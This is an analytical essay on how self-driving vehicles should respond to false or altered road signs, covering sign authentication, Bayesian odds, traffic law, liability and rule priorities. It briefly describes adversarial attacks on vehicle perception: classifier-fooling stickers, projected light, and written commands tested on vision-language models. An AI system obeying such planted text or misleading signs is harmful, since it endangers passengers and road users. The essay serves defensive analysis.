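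The vehicle has to check that the answer is authentic, and a digital signature makes this possible. The authority uses a secret key to create the signature from the record, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Changing the sign type or the location would make the signature invalid, so an attacker could not copy a valid record from one corner to another. *System and Method for Detecting Traffic Pole Attacks for Vehicles* (2023), a patent application, proposes a transmitter associated with the traffic pole that sends cryptographic data about the pole and its sign. This would avoid a query to a distant server, but somebody would have to install and maintain the transmitters.

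A signature proves who issued a record but not that the record is still correct. If a crew puts up an emergency stop sign at night and the office enters it the next morning, vehicles will for several hours find no record of a genuine sign. Towns and contractors that put up signs would have to report their work promptly, which is likely to cost more than the software in the vehicle. The two patent documents describe designs but do not show how well such a service would work in practice.

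### The odds at the corner

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these pieces of evidence. In terms of odds, it is

P(genuine | E) / P(false | E) = [P(genuine) / P(false)] × [P(E | genuine) / P(E | false)]

where *E* is the evidence. The first ratio on the right is how common genuine and false signs are before the vehicle considers the evidence. The second is how much likelier the evidence is with one than with the other.

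All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that each year 1 corner in 200 gains an official stop sign, which stays off the map for 7 days. Suppose also that 1 corner in 20,000 gains a false one, which stands for 2 days before somebody removes it. When a vehicle meets an unmapped stop sign, the starting odds that it is genuine are

(1/200 × 7) / (1/20,000 × 2) = 350

or 350 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. The camera's evidence is equally likely with the neighbour's sign and the city's, so the odds remain 350 to 1. If the sign is instead a board that somebody is holding by hand, with no school or roadworks nearby, that might be 1,000 times likelier with a false sign. The odds then fall to 0.35 to 1, and the probability that the sign is genuine is about 26%.

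The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Odds that the sign is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 350 to 1 | 99.7% |
| New signs reach the map in 1 day | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| False signs stand for 60 days | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Both of these changes | 1.7 to 1 | 62.5% |
| Hand-held board | 0.35 to 1 | 26% |
| No official record, where records cover 95% of new signs | 17.5 to 1 | 95% |
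| No official record, where records cover 99.9% of new signs | 0.35 to 1 | 26% |

The faster maps are updated, the more likely an unmapped sign is to be false, because genuine signs spend less time off the map. How long a false sign stays up matters just as much. A prankster's sign may be gone in two days, but one that the whole street likes could stay up for months.

The last two rows assume that a false sign never has an official record. Even with 95% coverage, a sign with no record is very probably genuine, because genuine signs that the authority failed to record are still much more common than false ones. The authority would have to record almost every new sign before a missing record was as strong evidence of a false sign as the hand-held board is.

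The calculation also assumes that there is a stop sign at the corner. On any given day, only about 1 corner in 10,000 has a genuine stop sign that is missing from the map. If the camera wrongly detected one at 1 corner in 1,000, its mistakes would outnumber the genuine new signs by about ten to one. The vehicle must therefore use the comparisons between images and sensors to rule out a misreading before it relies on the 350 to 1 figure.

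The vehicle also cannot multiply the ratios from several checks unless the checks are independent. Ten images of the same sticker, or reports from ten cars running the same software, may provide little more evidence than a single image or report. How sure the vehicle must be before it acts depends on how much harm each kind of error could do.

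## What the law requires when a sign is false or altered

The neighbour's stop sign is not official, but a driver who drives past it without stopping may still get a ticket, and if there is a crash, a court might find the driver negligent. The neighbour has also broken the law. When software is driving, it is less clear who is responsible for the mistake.

### The duty to obey

California drivers must obey official signs that regulate traffic, including temporary ones at roadworks. Shouse Law Group puts the typical 2026 ticket at about $234, plus a point on the driver's record.

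Section 440, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, defines an official device as one that is consistent with the state's uniform standards and placed "by authority of a public body or official having jurisdiction". A sign that a neighbour buys online and puts up without that authority is not official, even if it meets those standards in every detail.

A driver at the corner can't check who put a sign there. Under *Vehicle Code section 41101* (Public.Law), if a sign stands in roughly the position that the code requires, a court presumes that a lawful authority put it there, "unless the contrary is established by competent evidence". A driver ticketed at the neighbour's sign would have to rebut that presumption, but could do so with, for example, the city's record that it never approved a stop there.

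The presumption is a rule about proof in court, so it doesn't make the neighbour's sign official or tell software what to do. It does affect which mistakes are easy to defend. If a robotaxi drove through only because the sign was missing from its stored map, its operator would have to find better evidence later. The presumption is also consistent with the earlier estimate that an unmapped stop sign is usually genuine. It gives much less support to a stop sign on a T-shirt or a cone on a bonnet, because neither is in the right position.

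A driver who crashes after ignoring a sign may be negligent even if the sign was never properly authorised. In *Clinkscales v. Carver* (1943), the California Supreme Court considered a stop sign that a road foreman had put up in Imperial County to give gravel trucks the right of way on the crossing road. The county had never validly published the ordinance meant to authorise it. Herman Carver knew the sign was there, looked both ways and drove through without stopping. The resulting collision killed Richard Clinkscales.

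The trial judge had told the jury that failing to stop was negligence as a matter of law, so the jury could not decide that Carver had been careful enough. The Supreme Court upheld the instruction because other drivers relied on the sign, whatever the irregularity meant for a criminal charge. If drivers could ignore it, the sign "would become a trap for innocent persons who rely upon it". Two dissenting judges would have let the jury decide, and thought the evidence showed that Clinkscales had been speeding on the wrong side of the road.

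The ruling concerns signs that public authorities posted, so it does not settle the neighbour's case, but its reasoning about reliance applies to it fairly well. A driver on the other street may see the octagon and expect cross traffic to stop. A robotaxi that correctly identified the sign as unauthorised and drove on could still hit that driver.

### Legible to whom?

Many American traffic codes excuse drivers who could not have seen a sign. A local ordinance, Code Publishing's *Obedience to and Required Traffic-Control Devices; Presumption of Legality* (2001), bars enforcement if the sign was out of position or not legible enough for "an ordinarily observant person" to see.

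The test is what a person can see. Stickers that make a classifier misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign usually leave it legible to people, so a robotaxi's operator could not use this excuse. The table applies the presumption and the legibility rule to four kinds of change.

| Change | Status of the sign | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour puts up a realistic stop sign | Unofficial, but a court presumes it is official | Yes, unless evidence rebuts the presumption |
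| Stickers fool software, but people can still read the official sign | Official and legible | Yes |
| Somebody steals an official stop sign or puts a bag over it | Missing or illegible | Not enforceable, but the driver must still take care |
| Software reads a logo as a stop sign | No sign that a person would recognise | No |

Road authorities can make signs and markings easier for software to read. Part 5 of the 2023 edition of FHWA's manual, which is about automated vehicles, gives advice on matters such as the width of lane lines. The advice is for the authorities that install and maintain signs and markings, so it does not cover when a vehicle may disregard them.

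British law is similar to California's. Section 36 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence to disobey a sign of the prescribed size, colour and type lawfully placed on or near a road. The court assumes the sign meets these conditions unless somebody proves otherwise.

South Australia is stricter. Under AustLII's *Proof of lawful installation etc of traffic control devices*, courts hearing most prosecutions by the police or a council must "conclusively" presume that a device on or near a road is lawful. Evidence that a neighbour bought the sign would apparently not help the driver. For speed limits at roadworks, the presumption applies only if people were working there or the works made the road more dangerous than normal, so a driver has some protection against a limit that a crew forgot to take down. But if a vehicle ignored a sign because of good evidence that it was false, there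 might be a defence in California and none in South Australia.

### Penalties for altering a sign

*Vehicle Code section 21465* (Public.Law) bans unofficial signs and markings on or in view of a California highway, including any that imitate an official device, attempt to direct traffic or hide an official device. The ban applies regardless of motive, to worried neighbours as well as pranksters. It would also cover the written commands that researchers tested on vision-language models, since those attempt to direct traffic. A logo that software reads as a stop sign is a harder case because only the software would find it similar to an official device.

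*Vehicle Code section 21464* (Public.Law) forbids people without lawful authority to deface or remove an official device or attach "any material or substance" to it. This clearly covers stickers, whether or not they fool a vehicle. It less clearly covers projected light, because a projector attaches nothing to the sign and leaves it undamaged. A prosecutor might have to argue that the light defaced the sign for a few seconds or hid it from view.

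If nobody is hurt, the maximum fine is $5,000, according to losangelescriminallawyer.pro's *California Vehicle Code Section 21464 VC*. If the offence causes injury or death, prosecutors can charge it as a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison.

Prosecutors may also charge manslaughter after a death, but a case near Tampa, Florida, shows how hard it can be to prove who moved a sign. In February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove into an intersection without stopping, and a truck hit their car and killed them. The stop sign was lying beside the road. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, police charged three people aged 19 and 20, who admitted stealing other signs but denied touching this one. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that they had taken about 20 signs.

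Prosecutors argued that the three defendants had been stealing the stop sign when a car came along, and that they had fled and left it on the ground. A defence expert thought something had pushed the sign over. Another witness had seen a truck reversing towards it the day before the crash, and found it on the ground when he came back from lunch. The jury convicted all three in 1997, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison.

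They remained free on bond during their appeals. Several witnesses later testified that the sign had been down for days. In *Cole v. State* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the judge should have acquitted Christopher Cole of manslaughter but reversed his convictions because of the prosecutor's closing remarks in an "extremely close case". The other two defendants also won their appeals, and prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001.

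Video from robotaxis that regularly passed the intersection might have shown when the sign fell.

In England and Wales, section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence to intentionally put something on a road or interfere with a traffic sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if it would be obvious to a reasonable person that doing so is dangerous. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v D* (2006), the High Court considered a 16-year-old who, with a friend, had put a "Site Closed" sign in a lane of a Dorset road around midnight. Two women died when their car crashed just beyond it.

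Other drivers had passed the sign easily. It was visible from 150 metres, and a car at the 50 mph limit could brake in 53 metres. The youth court judge dismissed the case because the sign posed no obvious danger to a careful driver. The High Court ruled that he should have asked whether the danger would be obvious to a reasonable bystander. Such a bystander knows that many people drive badly, and that an obstruction can contribute to an accident even when bad driving is the main cause. The prosecution did not need to prove that the sign had caused the crash, and the court ordered a new hearing.

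This reasoning could extend to software that drives badly in particular situations. An ordinary bystander might not recognise a few abstract stickers as dangerous, but section 22A also requires the court to consider what the accused knew. Somebody who designed the stickers to fool a vehicle would know why they were dangerous.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a more serious offence for England and Wales, with a maximum of 14 years in prison. It applies if a section 22A offence causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction, and the infraction kills or seriously injures somebody. The offence was not yet in force in May 2026. It would cover stickers that make a vehicle run a stop sign, but might not cover a false sign that makes a vehicle brake suddenly and causes a rear-end collision, because the braking may not be an infraction.

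Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that another change in the same Act has been in force since 1 January 2026, extending the offence of tampering with a vehicle to its self-driving equipment and software. That offence protects the vehicle, so it would not normally apply to somebody who changed only a road sign.

### Whether a defaced sign counts as hacking

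Someone can make a vehicle malfunction by changing a road sign, without any access to the vehicle's computer. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether this would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Repeated or life-threatening offences under the Act carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and victims can also sue.

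They imagine the founder of a driverless car company who learns how to deface a stop sign so that driverless cars don't detect it. He takes his own fleet off the road and defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars runs a stop sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

The Act covers people who knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmits false information to the car. Courts have interpreted "transmission" broadly where public safety was at risk, and in *United States v. Mitra* a court applied the term to a radio signal that jammed an emergency dispatch centre.

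On the other side, the founder does not bypass any security measure. In *United States v. Kane*, a man won money from an electronic poker machine by pressing its buttons in an order that exploited a software flaw, and the court refused to treat this as hacking. Calo and colleagues also think it is a stretch to call small changes to a car's surroundings a transmission, and they doubt that such changes damage the detector without authorisation. They conclude that the law is unclear.

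A broad interpretation could also treat someone who wears make-up to fool facial recognition as a hacker, and the Act has no exemption for security researchers. It is unclear whether a person who defaces a sign has attempted to attack every passing car, including those with human drivers.

Stretching the federal Act to cover most altered road signs seems unnecessary, because state law already forbids altering them. The Act would mainly add heavier penalties. It might matter more for light attacks and other methods that state law covers less clearly, but a specific offence would be better than treating every misleading image as hacking.

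### Who answers for the vehicle

Traffic tickets normally go to the driver, but since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance when they see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law (Inside Global Tech). Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law), the notice must state the alleged violation, its time and place, and the vehicle's licence plate. The manufacturer has 72 hours to give the notice to the DMV. The manufacturer can contest the notice, which does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

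If a robotaxi drove through a stop sign that a neighbour had put up, the manufacturer could use the city's records to show that the sign was not official. It would have a weaker case if stickers had stopped the software from recognising an official stop sign, because an ordinary person could still have read it. The person who put up the stickers would also have committed an offence, but that would not obviously excuse the vehicle's violation.

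Land Line reports criticism that the law behind the notices, AB 1777, doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives one or fails to report it. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 partly fill this gap. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can restrict a fleet's size, locations or speed, or the weather it operates in, when public safety requires it. The order that took Waymo's driverless vehicles off California freeways in November had a similar effect, and was probably a much stronger incentive than any single notice.

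The same rules let local emergency officials send manufacturers an electronic order to keep vehicles out of an area. Companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of receiving it. This official closure doesn't depend on a camera reading a sign, so stickers or stray cones can't change it. But it applies only in emergencies, so it doesn't cover most new stop signs and planned lane closures. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that robotaxi operators must still meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements.

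The notices do not compensate anyone, but an injured person could sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. The court would have to decide how well the vehicle should have handled the altered sign. *Clinkscales* offers limited guidance, because Carver had seen and understood the sign he ignored.

British law settles more of the liability question in advance. Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* generally protects the person in charge of a self-driving vehicle from prosecution for how it drives. According to the Scottish Law Commission, an earlier Act makes insurers liable for injuries and then lets them claim against anyone else who is liable to the injured person. That might include the manufacturer or the person who altered the sign, although the commission acknowledged difficulties in applying product liability law to new technology. An injured person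 therefore doesn't have to wait for the insurer and the manufacturer to agree on why the software misread a sign.

Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate and address tricking is as irresponsible as inadequate security. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, already brings cases against companies whose security is poor enough to count as an unfair or deceptive practice. Calo and colleagues suggest the agency could treat poor resilience to known attacks on machine learning as a separate kind of unfairness, without calling those attacks hacking.

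This is persuasive for attacks that researchers have already published, such as the 2017 stop sign stickers, which a company can hardly call unforeseeable. But a company should not have to stop every known attack regardless of the side effects. Defences such as the one Saxena and colleagues improved also misread more clean signs, so a strict duty could make vehicles worse at reading genuine ones. It would be fairer to require companies to test against known attacks and use corroboration where they can.

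### Why people rarely trick human drivers

A company might reply that people have always been able to trick human drivers but rarely do. Anyone with a wrench can steal a stop sign, yet most signs stay in place. This is a good reason for a vehicle to trust an ordinary sign by default.

The evidence that tampering is rare is weaker than it appears. The defendants in Florida had taken about 20 signs, and the court in Dorset heard that other signs nearby had been moved. Deaths may be rare partly because human drivers handle many changes well, as did those who braked or steered around the "Site Closed" sign. If software handled the same pranks less well, there would be more crashes even if the pranks became no more common.

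Some of the usual restraints on tampering also disappear when only machines misread the change. Stealing a stop sign endangers everyone on the road, including the thief's own friends, but someone who targets a robotaxi may think that only a company will suffer, even though the vehicle could be carrying a passenger or hit a pedestrian.

These changes can also last longer, because people still read the sign correctly and have no reason to report it. In an invented example, 1,000 human drivers a day pass a corner where a stop sign has been stolen, and somebody reports it after one day. About 1,000 drivers have encountered the hazard by then. If 50 robotaxis a day pass a stop sign with misleading stickers that stay up for 60 days, they encounter the hazard 3,000 times. That total could be lower if the company noticed the first failure and warned its whole fleet.

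The threat of punishment is also weak if few offenders are caught. If one in 100 people who put stickers on signs paid the maximum $5,000 fine, the average would be $50 per person. In Denver, prosecutors initially declined to charge the man who boxed in Waymos with cones.

For now, the difficulty of the attacks probably protects vehicles more than the law does. Most sticker attacks failed on the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested, and a robotaxi's cameras may record anyone who works on a sign nearby. This protection would weaken if somebody published a design that reliably fooled a particular fleet. It is already weaker against written commands, because an attacker needs little more than a printer once somebody has found wording that works.

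The deterrence argument is therefore a poor reason to leave known attacks untested. The law is also unlikely to deter the neighbour who puts up a stop sign at the corner, who believes that it makes the street safer and may not know that putting it up is illegal.

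## Choosing how the vehicle responds

A vehicle can seldom be certain that a sign is genuine, so its response should depend on how likely the sign is to be genuine and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. On a quiet street, it should stop even for a stop sign that is probably false, because an unnecessary stop does little harm. On a freeway, it should usually not stop in its lane for the same sign, because an unnecessary stop there is much more dangerous.

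### The available responses

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lists examples of a "control strategy" for difficult conditions, including slowing down, getting help from a remote operator and stopping safely. A vehicle has slightly more options when a sign or marking is doubtful.

| Response | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
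| Carry on | No delay, and no surprise to other drivers | A possible crash if the sign is genuine |
| Adopt the more cautious reading | Protects people if the sign is genuine | Delay, and a possible rear-end collision if the vehicle brakes hard |
| Slow down and gather evidence | More images, and more time to choose | A short delay, and a speed difference from other traffic |
| Reroute | Avoids the sign altogether | A longer trip, and extra traffic on other streets |
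| Ask for remote assistance | A person can check records or phone the road authority | A wait, often with the vehicle stopped |
| Seek a minimal risk condition | The vehicle cannot drive into a hazard ahead | A blocked road, a stranded passenger and a possible collision from behind |

Slowing down early often makes sense because it leaves the other options open. A vehicle has more than twice as long to examine a sign at 15 mph as at 35 mph, and it can reroute only if it has not yet passed the last turning.

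The safety of a minimal risk condition depends on where the vehicle stops. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a document from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises proposed guidance for new United Nations rules on automated driving. The possible stopping places include the lane, the shoulder, somewhere off the highway and the nearest parking spot. A stop in a freeway lane would therefore count as a minimal risk condition, although it is far more dangerous than a stop in a parking spot. The document also reports that SAE International has proposed clearer wording, under which a vehicle must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. If a false sign appeared on a freeway, that wording would favour driving on to the next exit.

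### How sure the vehicle must be

Let *p* be the probability that the sign is genuine, C_obey the cost of obeying a false sign and C_ignore the cost of ignoring a genuine one. Obeying is a mistake only if the sign is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_obey. The expected cost of ignoring the sign is *p* × C_ignore. Obeying is the cheaper choice when

p > C_obey / (C_obey + C_ignore)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in any unit. The costs in this table are illustrative.

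| Situation | C_obey | C_ignore | Obey if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a quiet street, gentle stop | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Same sign, hard braking with a car close behind | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Stop sign beside a freeway, stop in the lane | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Cones closing a freeway lane with workers, stop in the lane | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| Same cones, move into an open lane | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |

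The hand-held board in the earlier example had a 26% chance of being genuine. That is far above the threshold for the quiet street, so the vehicle should stop there. Even if the harm from ignoring a genuine sign were set at only 100, the threshold would be 1%. On the freeway, the vehicle should not stop in its lane for the same board, because the drivers behind do not expect it to.

This does not justify driving through cones, as Waymo's vehicles did. The last two rows show how much the threshold depends on what obeying involves. A vehicle that can move into an open lane should do so even when the evidence of a closure is very slight.

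Slowing down to look again adds a third option. Suppose it costs *s* and has a probability *r* of settling whether the sign is genuine. It is worth doing if

s < r × min[ (1 − p) × C_obey, p × C_ignore ]

For the board beside the freeway, stopping has an expected loss of 370 and carrying on has an expected loss of 26. If slowing slightly adds a loss of 10 and resolves the uncertainty 80% of the time, it prevents an average loss of about 21, so the vehicle should slow down. On the quiet street, stopping has an expected loss of only 0.74, so the vehicle might as well stop.

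These calculations depend on a reasonable estimate of *p*. If stickers cause the software to assign a 99% probability that a stop sign is a speed limit sign, the formula gives the wrong answer.

### What a remote assistant can do

Under the European rules, a remote operator can start a safe stop, change the route or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes. After a safe stop, the operator can also ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. The operator may not drive the vehicle. The regulation does not apply to robotaxis in American cities, and the European Commission has amended it since 2022, but it shows how narrow a remote operator's role can be.

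Remote assistance is too slow for most decisions about a sign. If an answer takes ten seconds, a vehicle at 35 mph covers about 156 metres while it waits. A vehicle that needs help usually has to stop first, which it may need to avoid on a freeway.

The assistant also relies on the vehicle's cameras, so the neighbour's stop sign looks just as genuine on a monitor. But the assistant can check outside information, such as a list of planned roadworks. A person would probably also recognise faster than software that somebody has boxed the vehicle in with a ring of cones.

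Requests for help may arrive together, because vehicles running the same software tend to have trouble with the same sign. If 40 vehicles send requests at once and four assistants each spend a minute on a request, the last vehicle waits ten minutes for its answer. A company that staffs its control room for an average day could run short of assistants when someone attacks the fleet.

### Four candidate rules

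Engineers may prefer a few simple rules to a cost estimate for every sign, because other people can understand and check them. Four rules are plausible:

- An uncorroborated change may add caution but not remove it.
- No sign outranks avoiding a collision.
- Text in the scene is information, not a command.
- Authorised people on the spot outrank fixed signs.

The table shows what a vehicle would do if it had only one of these rules.

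| Change | Changes may only add caution | Collisions come first | Text is information | People outrank signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit raised from 30 to 80 | Keeps to 30 | Speeds up until it detects a hazard | Checks the number against the map | No help |
| Stop sign removed | Stops, if the sign is on the map | Yields only to traffic it can detect | No help | Helps only if an officer is directing traffic |
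| False closure | Obeys it | No help | Checks a written notice, but not cones | Passes if an official waves it through |
| Ring of cones | Stays trapped | Stays trapped, if it must not touch cones | No help | Leaves when police clear a way |
| Lane line leading into oncoming traffic | Unclear | Refuses, if it can detect oncoming vehicles | No help | Helps only if an official is directing traffic |

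A rule that lets a changed sign make the vehicle more cautious, but never less, works well for the raised limit and the missing stop sign. However, it makes the vehicle needlessly cautious after a city lawfully raises a limit or removes a stop sign. The rule fails badly on closures, since anyone with a few cones could close a street. It can also be dangerous, for example when a false sign makes the vehicle slow to 5 km/h on a motorway.

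Following a lane line can move a vehicle sideways, so it is hard to say whether following it is the more cautious choice. The rule could forbid a vehicle to leave its mapped lane unless other evidence supports the move, but road crews sometimes shift traffic across the centre line. A robotaxi that kept to its mapped lane might then drive into the work site.

Giving priority to avoiding collisions is the least controversial of the four, but it often takes effect too late. Suppose a hedge hides a crossing car travelling at 35 mph until the car is 20 metres from the corner, which it reaches about 1.3 seconds later. A robotaxi travelling at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop under hard braking, so it can't stop in time if it is closer than that to the car's path. The missing stop sign would have made the robotaxi slow down before the car came into view. Likewise, a vehicle on an empty road might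 follow a false line around a bend before it detects oncoming traffic.

Whether a ring of cones traps a vehicle depends on what counts as a collision. If the vehicle must not touch any object, a light plastic cone can hold it indefinitely. If only hitting people or vehicles counts, it could push through the cones to leave, but it could also push through cones into a real work site.

The rule about text would help against the written commands that Burbano and colleagues tested. Under this rule, a sign saying "proceed" could prompt the vehicle to look for a clear path, but the vehicle would proceed only if it found one. But a speed limit is also text, and it is legally binding. The rule therefore needs an exception for official signs, so the vehicle would still have to recognise which signs are official.

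Some written instructions from officials also need an exception. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British proposal for guidance on the UN rules, under which vehicles need strategies for instructions from "road safety agents". These agents may give instructions with lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or messages on a light bar. A vehicle should follow these written instructions because of who is displaying them, whatever their wording.

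If authorised people outrank signs, the vehicle can correctly cross a centre line when a flagger directs it to, which the other rules might prevent. The weakness of this rule is that the vehicle has to identify who is authorised. An attacker could put on a cheap high-visibility vest and send a robotaxi the wrong way. Uniforms also vary, and a volunteer at a street market may be entitled to close the road without wearing one.

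A vehicle could reduce this risk by stopping for anyone who signals it to stop, but requiring better evidence, such as a nearby patrol car or road crew, before it follows a signal to pass a closure. An impostor could still stop the vehicle, but anyone can already do that by stepping into the road.

### Repeated abuse

People who know that a robotaxi always stops for cones can stop it whenever they like. A fleet that always gives way may attract more people like the Denver attacker. One respondent to the UK government's consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), similarly warned that human drivers might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles that seemed too cautious.

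This objection is a good reason to count more than the first delay when estimating C_obey. Suppose that obeying one false sign on the quiet street leads to 100 more hoaxes, each adding 1 to C_obey. C_obey then rises from 1 to 101, and the threshold from 0.1% to about 9%. The vehicle should still stop for an ordinary stop sign that is missing from its map, and even for the hand-held board. Only very implausible signs, perhaps including one on a T-shirt, would fall below the threshold.

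Making the vehicle less predictable would be a poor way to handle altered signs. At the 350-to-1 odds given earlier, a fleet that randomly ignored some unmapped stop signs would run about 350 genuine ones for every false one it ignored. Other drivers would also find the vehicles' behaviour harder to anticipate.

A better approach is to stay cautious on the first encounter and adjust once an assistant has confirmed a hoax. The company can then reroute other vehicles and have an assistant respond sooner to the next report from the area. This works against a false sign fixed to a post, but not against someone who drives around Denver looking for robotaxis. Stopping him is up to the police and prosecutors, who were slow to act.

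The objection is strongest when the vehicle is carrying a passenger, because being trapped by a stranger is worse than being delayed. One possible exception would let the vehicle push past a lightweight cone at walking speed after an assistant had confirmed that the cones marked no real closure and that nobody was in the way. Many human drivers would do the same. But at 6 km/h the vehicle would take about 30 seconds to cover 50 metres, which is too slow to escape a determined attacker, and pushing past cones would not get it around the Corolla parked in front.

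### Ranking the rules

The four rules sometimes conflict, so the vehicle's software must specify which one prevails. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, used for this. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess in km/h. Ten seconds at 50 km/h would score 50, and two seconds at 60 km/h would score 30.

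A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. If the order is complete, the software compares two trajectories on the highest-priority rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. In one example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. The car crosses because avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, and this ranking expresses the second candidate rule mathematically.

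In the next example, an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, so the car will hit something whichever way it goes. Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that somebody else causes, so the car stays in its lane. They tested this on nuTonomy's planning software by giving it false input in which two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. With a single rule against all collisions, the software selected a swerve into the opposite lane, where the extra distance would reduce the speed of impact. When the rules took fault into account, it kept the car in its lane.

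An altered lane line could reverse the intended effect of this ranking. The software has to identify the vehicle's lane before it can determine who would be at fault. If a false line led the vehicle into the oncoming lane, the software might classify the oncoming driver as the one at fault.

Censi and colleagues argue that a rulebook lets a car learn minor preferences, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". The safety rules take priority over anything the car has learned. This does not protect against false information about the road, because the highest rule can only prevent collisions the software can foresee.

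Strictly ranking safety above delay also fits poorly with the threshold formula. On a quiet street where stopping is safe, the vehicle would have to stop even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that a stop sign was genuine. The threshold would be effectively zero, which would make the vehicle very easy to abuse with fake signs. On the freeway, stopping and continuing both risk a collision, so the vehicle has to compare the size of those risks, and ranking safety above delay doesn't help it choose.

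A rulebook can accommodate the formula if one rule covers both the harm from stopping and the harm from driving on. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted score, which is much like what the formula does with the two harms. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations should settle the most important priorities after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers. That would be a large job, since they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, compared with the 15 or so that nuTonomy's cars used.

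### Official standards

Current official standards do not settle most of these priorities. The UK government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026. *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (CMS, 2026) gives 9 September as the closing date for comments. Under the draft principles, vehicles should comply with signs, road markings and temporary restrictions, respond to hazards, behave predictably, follow instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials, and stay within their design limits.

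The draft does not rank the principles. If a false line leads into oncoming traffic, the principle about markings favours following it, while the principle about hazards favours not following it. A sensible regulator would put the hazard first, but it is harder to decide whether a vehicle should stop in a live lane for a closure that may not be genuine. The government also left cyber resilience out of the draft because it plans to cover that elsewhere, so the principles do not address deliberate attacks on sign recognition.

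The draft's overall standard, that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, is more useful for altered signs. Such a driver would stop at the neighbour's sign and at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but would probably drive past a man in a stop sign T-shirt. The comparison is less helpful when people and software have different information, as when a robotaxi has a record that the city never approved the neighbour's sign.

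The new UN rules set a similar standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved them in June 2026. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* lists duties to comply with traffic rules, avoid collisions and reduce risks from a system's limitations. UN rules for driver assistance are more lenient. According to EUR-Lex, they accept that a system may be unable to comply fully with every country's traffic rules, because the driver compensates.

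The UN rules for automated driving rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer would therefore probably have to explain, with evidence, how its vehicles handle altered signs, rather than pass a standard test that includes them.

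Needless stopping also matters because these rules restrict unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that ordinary behaviour, such as waiting to make an unprotected turn, does not break this requirement. Stopping once for a convincing false sign is arguably ordinary behaviour too, but that defence would be weaker for a fleet that blocks the same junction every morning for a sign it has already identified as false.

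More detailed guidance may not settle such cases either, because it explains the requirements "without introducing new obligations" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The working party behind the rules submitted a version to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. The United States does not automatically adopt UN regulations, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It belongs to a separate agreement with its own version of the rules, and a country may decline to adopt that version if it gives its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Neither version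 currently governs how robotaxis in San Francisco respond to traffic cones.

### A proposed order

None of these standards contains a complete rule for altered signs. The following order is a proposal that combines the four candidate rules with the cost threshold:

1. Avoid hitting people and vehicles, whatever a sign or line indicates.
2. Follow authorised people over fixed signs, but require stronger evidence for a signal to pass a closure than for a signal to stop.
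3. If the camera, map and official records disagree, keep to the more cautious instruction until there is corroboration, and comply in the least dangerous way available.
4. Treat all other text as evidence about the road.

The first step has the widest support. Censi and colleagues rank human safety first, and DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, lists priority for human life among the duties in the European rules. The British draft principles and the proposed UN guidance both support obeying officials, but neither sets a higher standard of evidence for signals to proceed.

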